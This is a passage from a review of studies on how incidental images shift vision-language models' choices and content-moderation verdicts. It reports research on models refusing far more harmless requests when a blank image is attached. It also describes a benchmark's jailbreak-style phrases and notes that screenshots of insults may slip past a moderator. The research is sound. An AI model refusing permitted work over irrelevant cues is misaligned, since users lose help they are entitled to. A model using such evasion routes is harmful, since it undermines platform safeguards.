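The experiment didn't include a bland picture, such as a grey rectangle, which might have had less influence than the artificial scenes with people used in both groups. We therefore can't attribute all of Pixtral's increase to the mere presence of a picture. Omar and colleagues also emphasised the presence of a picture over its content in their idiom experiment, but their figures don't rule out that some pictures had more effect than others either.

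The answer format is another possible cause. The models always answered "C" to cooperate and "D" to defect. If attaching a picture makes Pixtral more likely to answer "D" for reasons unrelated to the game, its defection rate would rise in the same way. Swapping the meanings of the letters would test this.

### Red and green choices

In a second experiment, Ong put the payoff table in the picture and coloured two of its cells. One version showed mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, and the other reversed the colours. Only the colours were incidental, since the payoffs were relevant to the models' task.

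Gemini 2.0 Flash defected in 38.0% of 1,000 choices when mutual defection was coloured red and 96.4% when it was green. Switching from red to green also raised GPT-4o's defection rate from 1.3% to 8.2%, Pixtral's from 3.0% to 12.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 40.8% to 46.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-3.2 showed no significant difference. Claude had responded to the aggressive pictures, however, so a model that doesn't respond to one kind of cue may still respond to another.

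GPT-4o's defection rate rose by 6.9 percentage points with the colours, about five times its increase with aggressive pictures. The published effect size was smaller, at 0.16 compared with 1.31 for the pictures, because Ong used a different measure for the colours. That measure, phi, treats every choice as a separate value and does not grow with the number of choices. Comparing the two effect sizes directly would wrongly suggest that the aggressive pictures had the stronger effect.

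The colour result comes from a single pair of pictures and may depend on their design. Still, it suggests that when a model needs a picture to make a decision, it can also respond to the picture's irrelevant features. A moderation test could check for this by changing only the background colour of a meme.

### News pictures and resharing

In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026) studied whether models rate news as more likely to be shared when it comes with a picture. They collected 500 political news items, half true and half false, from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, along with the picture stored with each fact-check. Most of the items dated from after mid-2024, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

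Four VLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B) received each item with and without its picture. The models reasoned step by step and then rated how likely a social media user would be to repost the item, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers described the user in 24 ways, for instance by personality or political party, and also ran a version without a description. They collected ten answers for each combination and counted ratings of 4 and 5 as decisions to repost.

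Across the four models, pictures raised the sharing rate by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. GPT-4o-mini's rate for false news rose by 20.1% and Qwen2-VL's by 21.2%. These are relative increases, so a 20% rise would take a model from sharing 30 false items in 100 to sharing 36. Plebe and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the answers and estimated an average absolute increase of about 7 percentage points.

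The models shared true news more often even without pictures, so the same absolute increase is a smaller relative increase for true news. This only partly explains the gap, because the absolute increase was also about 2.5 points larger for false news. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model for which pictures did not have a significantly larger effect on false news than on true news.

Qwen2-VL often chose "strongly agree" when there was a picture, and its repeated answers became more consistent. For false news, agreement among the ten answers rose from 0.60 to 0.81 (1 is perfect). The preference for "strongly agree" could be a general bias towards agreeing, but in the experiments with irrelevant text, the same model shifted towards "no" when an unrelated sentence came with the "possibly related" wording. A tester therefore should not assume that added material always pushes a particular model in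 one direction.

### Whether the news pictures were evidence

The swap test is hard to apply here because the models were predicting what a user would do, and Plebe and colleagues had no record of what such users did. The researchers cite evidence that visual content attracts more engagement on social media. If so, a model that predicts more sharing when there is a picture could be making a reasonable forecast.

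A picture can also be evidence for or against a claim. A photograph of a politician signing a document might support a claim about a new law, but a standard portrait of the same politician would add little. The dataset probably contains both kinds, because its pictures were the main images from fact-checking articles, chosen to illustrate a story.

The instructions also encouraged the models to use the pictures as evidence. When a picture was attached, the models had to identify elements in the image that supported the message, but not elements that counted against it. With text alone, they instead had to identify arguments presented in support of the news. Some of the increase in sharing could therefore come from the request to look for support in the picture.

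As a control, Plebe and colleagues paired the news text with a blank image. Sharing rates did not differ significantly from those in the text-only condition, and for GPT-4o-mini the effect was close to zero. The researchers conclude that the increase came from the meaning of the pictures. The control makes it unlikely that attaching just any image was enough to raise sharing rates, but it can't separate the effect of the picture's meaning from the effect of the change in instructions.

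An unrelated photograph with the same instructions would be a better test. If a photograph of a lake raised sharing as much as the original news picture did, the model would be responding to the presence of a photograph. If only the news picture raised sharing, the model would be using a connection between the picture and the claim. The researchers recommend that future studies pair the same news text with different pictures. They compared pictures dominated by people with other pictures and found no measurable difference overall, but this gives little information about how well each picture supported its story.

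*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested credibility in a more controlled way by varying the layout and logo of news pages that models rated. With no logo, the layout of a verified news source gave a log-odds of +0.41 in favour of credibility, or a probability of about 60%. With a real logo, the log-odds rose to +5.82, or more than 99%. The BBC's name and the image of its logo each contributed to its rating.

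A logo is reasonable evidence of a source's reliability, although anyone can copy one. It has no bearing on whether a caption insults somebody, so a test for incidental effects could show the model the same insult with and without a logo and check whether the logo makes its verdict more lenient.

### Dilemmas inside the picture

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, compared the same moral dilemmas in words and in pictures. Their Moral Dilemma Simulation presents each case in three modes:

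- **Text:** the model receives a short written description.
- **Caption:** the model first describes a picture of the scene and transcribes the dilemma printed in it, then decides from its own description and transcript.
- **Image:** the model decides directly from the picture, which contains both the scene and the printed dilemma.

One part of the study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. The ratio of people saved to people sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. In text mode, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10% of cases at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. In image mode, it acted in 30% to 35% of cases whatever the ratio.

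The picture made the model choose to act more often when acting led to the most deaths and less often when acting saved the most lives. A moderation system with the same problem would be worse at separating harmful posts from harmless ones.

LLaVA-1.6-34B changed differently, acting in about 10% of cases in text mode and nearly all cases in image mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B were more consistent across modes. For most models, results in caption mode were similar to those in text mode, so extra scene detail doesn't seem to explain the change.

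Yang, Xu and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had trouble reading the dilemma and weighing the numbers in a single step. Their transcriptions were more than 95% similar to the printed text, but a model that can copy text accurately may still use it poorly when making a decision. Caption mode gave the models a separate step for reading, which may be why it worked better.

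Each picture in this experiment contained the entire dilemma, so the pictures were not incidental. The study measures what happens when the same case is presented as an image instead of text. It does not estimate the effect of placing an incidental picture, such as one of a lake, beside a written post.

It is more relevant to posts whose words are part of a picture, such as screenshots and memes. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer in the text and caption modes but almost never did in image mode. If a platform treats a refusal as a sign of harm, a user might get a more lenient verdict by posting an insult as a screenshot.

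The study also reports that the characters' attributes, such as race and profession, dominated some models' decisions in image mode. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these attributes accounted for 58% of the measured influence in caption mode and 95% in image mode. But these percentages are shares of the total measured influence, so the attributes' share could rise just because the numbers of people had less influence. When the researchers varied one attribute at a time, most preferences between groups were weaker in image mode than in caption mode.

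### Symbols compared with pressure in words

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how visual hints and verbal pressure affect the moral judgements of 23 open VLMs. The models judged whether behaviour in pictures and descriptions labelled by human experts was morally acceptable. The researchers then checked whether the answer changed when they added verbal pressure or put a symbol over the picture, such as a green tick or a red cross.

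The researchers grouped the cases as personal, interpersonal or societal. Across the three groups, the average rates of changed answers were:

| Addition | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Tick, cross or similar symbol | 11.6% to 13.0% |
| Misleading written justification | 40.7% to 44.6% |
| User repeatedly rejects the answer | 57.6% to 60.0% |

The written pressure changed far more answers than the symbols did, but it had advantages in the comparison. Another language model wrote the justifications specifically to rationalise a different judgement. In the last condition, the user could object up to five times, and a change at any point counted. A tick appeared only once and gave no reasons. The results show that these symbols were weaker than this particular pressure, but they don't establish that pictures generally matter less than words.

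The symbols also suggested an answer more directly than most incidental images do. The emojis in the sentiment experiment were similar, although a tick only suggests approval and does not name one of the permitted labels. Testing a meaningless symbol for comparison, such as a grey circle, would show how many answers change just because something covers part of the picture.

The low average also includes several older models with weak vision. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed about 2% of its answers when a symbol was present, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed 24.5% to 27.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness of some early LLaVA models to their limited ability to interpret images.

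Weak vision probably doesn't explain why kind and aggressive pictures didn't affect LLaMA-3.2-11B differently. The model's choices varied from picture to picture, and emojis had strongly affected its sentiment labels.

### Older models and missing replications

The prisoner's dilemma and resharing experiments used only models from 2024 or early 2025, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 and 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLaVA-1.6, LLaMA-3.2, Pixtral, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. The two moral studies include somewhat newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3-VL series from 2025, but none from 2026. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the prisoner's dilemma or resharing results on models released this year.

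It is hard to predict what a replication would find, because newer and larger models are sometimes more stable. In the idiom experiment, GPT-5.2 changed about half as many labels as the average model when a picture was attached. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text. The study added positive or negative emotions to a narrator's account without changing the action, and the moral ratings of smaller models shifted more than those of larger ones.

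Larger models were not reliably less affected by the symbols, though. Qwen3-VL-8B changed 6.6% to 8.4% of its answers, while the larger Qwen3-VL-30B changed 21.5% to 25.2%. Better vision might make a model more sensitive to what a picture suggests, even as better reasoning helps it recognise that the picture is irrelevant.

### How closely these tasks resemble moderation

The four main experiments correspond to different situations in moderation:

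| Task | Role of the picture | Correct answer | Nearest moderation case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Suggests kindness or aggression | None | A borderline post with a suggestive picture |
| Resharing news | Illustrates the news item | Unknown, since nobody recorded what users did | A misleading claim with a news photograph |
| Moral dilemmas | Contains the whole case | Disputed | An insult posted as a screenshot |
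| Moral judgements with symbols | Shows the behaviour, with a symbol added on top | Labels from human experts | A relevant picture with an irrelevant symbol |

The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the four in which the whole picture is incidental. But its prompt leaves more room for a picture to influence the answer than a moderation prompt should, because the game has no rule that makes cooperating or defecting correct. A clear moderation policy narrows the choice, so a suggestive picture may have less influence.

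Each model in the first experiment also faced the same written decision every time. The 60 pictures therefore provide some evidence of how the effect varies between pictures but none of how it varies between texts, which matters because a moderation system processes many different posts.

The direction of the effect may not carry over either. In the game, the model chooses its own action, and aggressive pictures made selfish actions more common. A moderator instead judges what somebody else wrote. An aggressive picture could raise the margin for "violates" by making an ambiguous remark seem more threatening, or lower it by making harsh language seem normal in comparison, and we can't infer from the game which is more likely.

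The moral judgements are closer to moderation in this respect, because the model evaluates behaviour that somebody else describes. However, Park and colleagues found that a model's explanation can refer to a picture that did not affect its verdict, so a tester still has to change the picture and compare the verdicts.

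## Evidence from moderation classifiers

No one appears to have published a direct test, which would give a guard model or commercial moderation service the same post with different incidental images and compare the verdicts. The evidence from moderation research is therefore indirect. The closest studies either give guard models blank or random images without comparing verdicts on the same text, or keep the text fixed but measure whether a chatbot refuses to answer.

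### Guard models and harmless pictures

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether incidental image content changes the verdicts of guard models. It tests 15 guard and general-purpose models on queries that combine text with images, audio or video, and two parts of the test involve harmless pictures.

In the first part, the researchers randomly paired ordinary pictures from a general perception test with phrases common in jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. One such phrase says that the bottom of the image names an activity and asks for the steps to perform it. Neither the phrases nor the pictures are harmful, so any "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. In the second part, they replaced the pictures in queries from safety datasets with blank ones of the same size, which removed any harmful visual content.

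The guard models produced many false alarms. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models may base their verdicts on spurious evidence, such as the wording of a phrase, rather than on an understanding of what makes a query unsafe.

The random pairing is close to the missing experiment because it puts the same phrases beside many unrelated pictures. But the researchers count false alarms over the whole set, so a guard that reacted only to certain phrases could produce the same total as one that reacted only to certain pictures. The queries with blank pictures have no version without a picture, so a false alarm could come from the blank picture or from the words. The texts are also requests to a chatbot, not posts on a platform.

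Any future test will also need a baseline for how often verdicts change when the input stays the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that, for a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, regenerating the reasoning for the same text changed 2.5% of verdicts. This rate is for text and would probably be higher for borderline posts.

The study also found that the guard's verdict was usually fixed before the guard wrote any reasoning. If so, asking a guard to reason first may do little to remove an image's influence, because the image has already affected the internal state that determines the verdict.

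### The same request with a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, did hold the text fixed, but they measured refusals by chatbots. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. The image file was identical for every request, so it could not contain information about any of them. They used three sets of 100 harmless requests: neutral instructions, borderline questions that look toxic but are not, and questions on the same topics as a set of harmful requests. These are the refusal rates without and with the blank image:

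| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

The image made three of the four models refuse far more borderline questions, but only one of them became noticeably stricter on neutral instructions. This pattern would occur if the image made the models more inclined to refuse every request by a similar amount.

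The borderline questions in the table all concern deception or harassment, which the researchers acknowledge was a sampling mistake. They repeated the test with 300 questions from ten categories and report that the increase was spread across topics.

A blank image can't suggest violence or kindness, so the result is strong evidence that the mere presence of an image affects refusals. For some models, the image's content also mattered. A line drawing raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate to 63%, compared with 34% for the blank image, and a black canvas raised it 22 points more than a white one of the same size. GPT-4o-mini's rate varied by no more than 8 points across the image changes tested. The researchers did not test natural photographs.

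If people attach images more often to risky requests, a model could reasonably treat an attachment as weak evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues could not check whether people do this, but they point out that such a model should respond equally to any uninformative image, since a black canvas is no more suspicious than a white one.

Telling the models to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the blank image alone had made no difference, but the instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%. Even with no image attached, parts of the instruction raised the model's refusal rate. "Respond to the text of the request" raised it from 14% to 24%, and mentioning "any file attached" raised it to 40%. Omar and colleagues' idiom experiment added a similar instruction whenever it attached a picture, so these results are another reason to suspect that the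 instruction caused some of the changed labels there.

Another experiment tested whether the models refused more just because an image makes the input longer. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the borderline questions without an image. When the questions were padded with irrelevant sentences to match the token counts of three sizes of blank image, it refused 47%, 50% and 54%. With the images themselves, it refused 73%, 76% and 86%. Simple dilution of attention by extra tokens therefore can't explain why this model refused more with images.

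The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own computers, so a commercial provider's safety filter could not have caused the increase either. Among other open models, the blank image had no significant effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-8B, and it raised the share of harmful requests that Pixtral-12B answered from 48% to 81%. Finding that images make one moderation model stricter therefore does not show that they will make another stricter.

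### What the added strictness costs

The blank image also reduced the share of harmful requests answered, from 18% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o-mini. These requests were built the same way as the borderline ones. Whether this reduction is worth the extra refusals depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is.

Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful. Let $\Delta_h$ be the fall in the rate of harmful answers and $\Delta_b$ the rise in the rate of refusing harmless requests. Per request, the image prevents $\pi\Delta_h$ harmful answers and causes $(1-\pi)\Delta_b$ false refusals. The two balance when one harmful answer is $k$ times as bad as one false refusal, where

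$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_b}{\Delta_h}$$

For Claude, the second fraction is 51/18, or about 2.8. If half of the borderline requests were harmful, the image would be worth including as long as a harmful answer was at least 2.8 times as bad as a false refusal. If only one in 100 were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be at least about 280 times as bad. The same calculation applies to a moderation system that becomes stricter when a post has a picture, with wrongly removed posts in place of false refusals.

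### Refusals are different from verdicts

Most research on oversensitivity to images concerns refusals. An early example is MOSSBench, released by Li, Zhou and colleagues in 2024, which has 300 harmless queries with pictures that look alarming but are harmless in context. Some models mistakenly refused as many as 76% of the queries. That figure doesn't measure how many of the same queries the model would have refused with a bland picture.

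A chatbot decides whether to help with a request, while a moderation model decides whether someone else's post breaks a rule. For example, a chatbot might decline to discuss self-harm with a worried parent because a bad answer could be dangerous. An equally cautious moderator would remove the parent's question, even though it would not break most platforms' rules.

Refusals also depend heavily on how the operator tells the model to behave. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested models on image-text queries with instructions that emphasised either harmlessness or helpfulness. Gemini 1.5 refused 62.4% of borderline queries under the harmlessness instruction and 10.4% under the helpfulness instruction, while its refusal rate for unsafe queries fell from 90.8% to 53.9%. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the helpfulness instruction raised the refusal rate for safe queries from 12.9% to 22.7% and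 lowered it for unsafe queries from 71.2% to 57.5%, so the model became worse at distinguishing the two.

A moderation prompt doesn't ask the model to help with anything, so the model may be less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues explicitly make no claim about guard models. Their results are most relevant to a platform that uses a general chat model as its moderator and counts a refusal as a sign of harm. On such a platform, a picture could trigger a refusal that gets a borderline post removed, even though the model never classified the post as breaking a rule.

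### Combining safe and unsafe parts

The main task in *VLSU* is closer to moderation, because the models classify content instead of responding to it. The benchmark contains 8,187 pairs of real pictures and written queries. Human annotators labelled the picture, the query and the pair as a whole separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content refers to something harmful without promoting it, as a history lesson might.

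When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models classified about 90% of the pairs correctly. When the picture and text were each safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy was about 20% to 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three labels. One such pair combines a picture of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". In these examples of implicit toxicity, the pictures help determine the correct verdict, and the models gave them too little weight.

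When one part of a pair was unsafe, the models made the opposite mistake. They often labeled pairs that were safe or borderline overall too severely, for example when harmless text about a historical event accompanied a disturbing picture. This resembles a suggestive image making a verdict stricter, but the annotators had judged the picture itself unsafe. On a platform that bans such pictures, the picture would be the reason to remove the post.

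Palaskar and colleagues also found that in 34% of the errors on whole pairs, the model had labelled both the picture and the text correctly when it received them separately. The researchers take this as evidence that models can classify each part correctly and still fail to combine the information.

The accuracy figures suggest a more modest reading. GPT-4o labelled 71.8% of the pictures and 79.0% of the texts correctly. If its errors on the two were independent, it would get both right for about 57% of pairs, and the same calculation gives between 39% and 58% for the other five models with published figures. Among the wrong verdicts, the share with both parts labelled correctly was 34%, lower than any of these, so mistakes about one part probably contributed to many of them. A correct label is also weak evidence of understanding, because a model can label a photograph of a rooftop "safe"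 without noticing how high the roof is.

Across all the pairs, the models' verdicts matched their verdicts on the text alone more closely than their verdicts on the picture alone. This fits the earlier findings that models favour text, but those findings don't rule out an effect from incidental images.

The benchmark can't measure that effect, since no picture appears twice and a model wrote each text to suit its picture. Its results may also be out of date, since the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025. They scored 74.6 on F1 when choosing between safe and unsafe, compared with 91 for people. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags, and 100 is perfect.

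### Modality bias in guard models

Guard models tend to moderate text better than images. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this modality bias and attributes it to training data that contains much more text than images. A guard trained mostly on text can reduce its total error by learning which words are harmful, but learning about images reduces that error only a little.

Their comparison shows how large the gap can be. These are F1 scores for judging users' prompts, with the text column averaged over seven tests:

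| Model | Text | Text and image | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision | 85.7 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 85.4 | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 89.8 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| ProGuard-7B | 90.0 | 88.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 76.0 | 73.7 |

LlamaGuard3-Vision scored zero, meaning it did not correctly flag a single unsafe picture. *SingGuard* (2026) found nearly the same failure on other pictures, with the model scoring 0.25 out of 100 at detecting weapons and 18.75 at detecting violence.

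A guard can have a high modality bias without being easily influenced by incidental images. Weak vision can even protect a model from this influence, which may be why the older LLaVA models barely responded to symbols.

To reduce the bias, Yu and colleagues assembled 29,070 texts, 30,000 image-text pairs and 27,954 pictures, balancing safe and unsafe examples. They then used this data to train a VLM with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Pictures now accounted for a much larger share of the errors the model had to correct.

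Balancing safe and unsafe examples matters for a different reason. Suppose a fraction $u_I$ of the training examples with a picture are unsafe, and a fraction $u_T$ of those without one. If the picture is otherwise uninformative, a model that learns these frequencies will raise its margin whenever a picture is present by

$$\Delta m = \log\frac{u_I}{1-u_I} - \log\frac{u_T}{1-u_T}$$

If 90% of the examples with pictures are unsafe and 50% of the rest are, the shift is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. A post that scored 0.20 as text alone would score 0.69 with any picture attached. This would be a pure presence effect, and it's a realistic risk because many multimodal safety datasets contain only unsafe queries. The shift is zero if the two groups have equal shares of unsafe examples.

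The balance in ProGuard's data has a weakness, however, because the safe and unsafe image-text pairs come from different datasets. The unsafe pairs come from BeaverTails-V, in which every query is unsafe, so the researchers added safe pairs from a general captioning dataset. The two sources probably differ in picture style and text form. A model could partly learn to tell the datasets apart, and then treat an incidental picture as suspicious because it resembles the pictures in BeaverTails-V.

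We also can't tell how much the balancing helped, because Yu and colleagues don't compare balanced with unbalanced data in their main experiments. They compare three ways of training a model on their data, none of which was clearly best. ProGuard also had the advantage of training on examples from BeaverTails-V and LlavaGuard, the sources of the image-text and image tests. If the BeaverTails-V test contains only unsafe queries, a guard that flagged every pair would score 100.

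### Newer guards and their training labels

Guard models have improved quickly since then. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.4 on prompts with images, compared with 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports 83.8 on multimodal tests for a guard with only 3 billion parameters, though the two studies used different tests. Shieldstral was trained on 45.2 million open-source text samples, 4.4 million synthetic text samples and 4.5 million samples with images, so a guard can score well on images without equal amounts of each kind of data.

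Shieldstral answers a written question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. It uses the two-answer score described earlier, with "yes" and "no" as the answers and a threshold of 0.5, so a tester could measure how much a picture changes its margin.

Part of the guard's training should make it less prone to answer bias. About 30% of the questions about images are reversed, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so answering "yes" whenever a picture is present would produce many errors.

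The labels for image-text pairs are cruder. The developers ask about the picture, the text and the combination separately, and label the combination unsafe if either part is unsafe. This rule works for incidental images, because adding a safe picture to a post never changes the label. But it would also label the insult paired with the neighbour's photograph as safe, because neither part is unsafe alone.

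The developers varied the questions far more than the pictures because editing many images is difficult. The guard therefore often trained on the same content with different questions, which teaches it to apply the rule in the question. Training on the same text with different harmless pictures would teach it more directly to ignore irrelevant pictures.

Careless labels can also teach a classifier to flag harmless pictures. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) examines a common way of producing training data, in which a language model rewrites a safe caption as a harmful one and an image generator illustrates it. Earlier datasets labelled both the new caption and the image unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a classifier trained on that label could learn to associate offices with fraud.

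Poppi and colleagues labelled the caption and picture in each generated pair separately. They found that 30.5% of pairs had an unsafe caption and a safe picture, and 8.4% had a safe caption and an unsafe picture. They used these labels to retrain CLIP, an encoder that represents pictures and captions in the same numerical space. The training moves an unsafe picture or caption towards a safe counterpart and keeps safe ones close to their original positions, so in a mixed pair only the unsafe part moves. The resulting model, ShieldCLIP, gives no moderation verdicts, so the study is evidence of a source of error in training data but doesn't measure how often guards make that error.

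### Details inside the moderated picture

An incidental part of a picture can also influence the verdict. A meme might break a rule because of its caption and the person it shows, while the kitchen in the background is irrelevant. If kitchens are more common in a training set's sexist memes than in its other memes, a classifier may learn to give a higher score to any meme that shows a kitchen.

*Recognizing Misogynous Memes* (Rizzi et al., 2023) proposes a way to estimate which elements of a meme bias a classifier towards one label, and a method for correcting the bias. To use invented numbers, suppose a kitchen appears in 60 of the 500 misogynous memes in a training set and in 10 of the 500 harmless ones. A kitchen is six times as common in the misogynous group, so a classifier that treated it as independent evidence would add $\log 6$, or about 1.8, to the margin of every meme that shows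 one. That would raise a harmless cooking joke from a score of 0.20 to 0.60.

High accuracy doesn't rule out such a shortcut, because the test set usually contains the same correlation as the training set. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on models' internal states, arguing that researchers commonly report how accurately a probe detects unsafe inputs without checking whether the probe relies on the context or on simpler properties of the image.

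Editing only one detail of an image is a better test. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, did this with details that should change the verdict. They started with unsafe pictures. For each one, a language model wrote an instruction for removing the unsafe feature, such as an insulting gesture, and an image editor applied it. A VLM then answered simple questions about the result to check that the right feature had changed. About 72% of the edits failed this check, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye, leaving 1,510 pairs.

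Each model received one picture at a time with a written policy and had to answer "yes" or "no". No model was right more than 76% of the time, and most were a few percentage points less accurate than on ordinary pictures from the same source. The most common error was to call both versions of a picture safe. InternVL3-14B, for example, flagged only 20.9% of the unsafe pictures.

The unedited parts of the scene evidently influenced many of these verdicts more than the detail that mattered. The errors were also more common when LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder represented the two versions as nearly identical, so part of the problem arises before the language model compares the picture with the policy. These errors are failures to respond to relevant details. Helbling and colleagues did not test the effect of changing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a wall, although the same editing method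 could be used to do so.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) compares a model's score for a whole picture with its score for the same picture with the central region removed. If the score hardly changes, the background is probably responsible for the score. Adding this comparison to the moderation method raised recall, the share of unsafe pictures it caught, from 90.5% to 91.2%, and slightly reduced how often the model needed a longer reasoning step. The gain is too small to show that backgrounds often cause errors, and recall doesn't count harmless pictures that the method wrongly flags.

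The clearest effect of a single detail is again on refusals. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) on whether models judge situations to be safe. Models refused 73.1% of the time when part of a picture was marked with a red circle, and 41.8% of the time when the circle in the same place was white. People often use red to mark danger, so the models may have learned to treat the colour as a warning even when the scene is the same.

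*Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025) tested vision-language models on judging whether social media posts supported or opposed a given target. The models relied more on a post's text than on its image, and within the image they relied significantly more on any text than on the other visual content. This held across the seven languages in the study.

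Stance detection doesn't involve applying a platform rule, so these results don't show how many moderation verdicts such text would change. But suppose a post complaining about ticket prices includes a photograph of a football crowd. The results suggest that the photograph might influence the verdict more if a banner in the background reads "Destroy them" than if the banner is blank, although neither the crowd nor the banner is relevant to the complaint.

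## Attention and awareness in people and in models

Suppose a human moderator removes the complaint about ticket prices because of the banner in the crowd. She might not have consciously seen the banner. She might have read it without realising that it made the complaint seem more hostile, or she might have realised this and failed to allow for it. Each case needs a different remedy. A warning to disregard the banner may not help someone who never noticed it, or someone who was already trying to ignore it.

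Psychologists have developed ways to tell these cases apart. Some of their methods work on a VLM, and others depend on features that a VLM doesn't have.

### How experiments control what people notice

Experimenters can stop people from noticing a prime by showing it briefly and covering it with a mask, a meaningless pattern that interrupts its processing. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (1998), in *Imaging Unconscious Semantic Priming*, flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters and then showed a second number. People had to decide whether the second number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, although they could barely tell whether a first number had appeared.

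To check awareness, experimenters tell people about the hidden primes and ask them to detect each one. The usual score is

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

where $H$ is the share of trials with a prime on which the person says "yes", $FA$ is the share of trials without a prime on which they say "yes", and $z$ converts each share to a point on the standard normal curve. A score of 0 means that the person is guessing. Someone who says "yes" on 30 of 50 trials with a prime and 25 of 50 without one has a score of 0.25, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.75. That person could be guessing, or could be seeing some of the primes.

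Selecting only people who score near zero doesn't solve this problem. Shanks (2017) explained in *Regressive Research* that some of them will have scored low by chance and may have seen the primes.

The delay between prime and target determines how much time people have to form an expectation. In *Semantic Priming and Retrieval from Lexical Memory*, Neely (1977) told people to expect part of a building, such as DOOR, after the word BODY. When the target came a quarter of a second after the prime, people were still faster to recognise words for body parts. With a delay of two seconds, they were faster to recognise words for building parts and slower to recognise words for body parts. Both results are priming, but only the second depends on a deliberate expectation.

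Experimenters also ask people afterwards what they saw and what they think the study was about. People may have forgotten by then, or a pointed question may suggest an influence they had not noticed.

The three possibilities for the moderator require different evidence:

| What happened | Evidence in a person | Closest evidence in a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the prime | Cannot detect or identify it better than chance | Cannot answer questions about the image |
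| Saw it but did not notice its influence | Describes it but denies that it mattered | Describes the image when asked, but the explanation of a changed verdict doesn't mention it |
| Noticed the influence but failed to correct it | Reports the influence, yet the answer still shifts | The explanation calls the image a distraction, yet the verdict still changes |

### Pictures that change how people judge a symbol

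*An Inkblot for Attitudes* (Payne, Cheng and colleagues, 2005) introduced the affect misattribution procedure, which resembles judging a borderline post with a suggestive image beside it. A pleasant, unpleasant or neutral picture appears for 75 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 125 milliseconds and a Chinese character for 100 milliseconds. People who can't read Chinese then judge whether the character is more or less pleasant than average.

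People tend to judge a written character they can't read more favourably after seeing a pleasant picture than after an unpleasant one. Across six experiments, direct warnings to avoid this bias did not reduce it, and the effect was strong at both fast and slow presentation rates. But people have almost nothing else to base their judgement on when they can't read the character, so the picture can influence them more than it could beside a readable post and a written rule.

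Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on awareness. Bar-Anan and Nosek (2012) found a larger effect among people who later said they had intentionally rated the pictures instead of the characters. Payne and colleagues replied in 2013 that people may invent such intentions afterwards to explain their answers. In one of their experiments, letting people pass whenever they felt a picture was influencing them did not reduce the effect.

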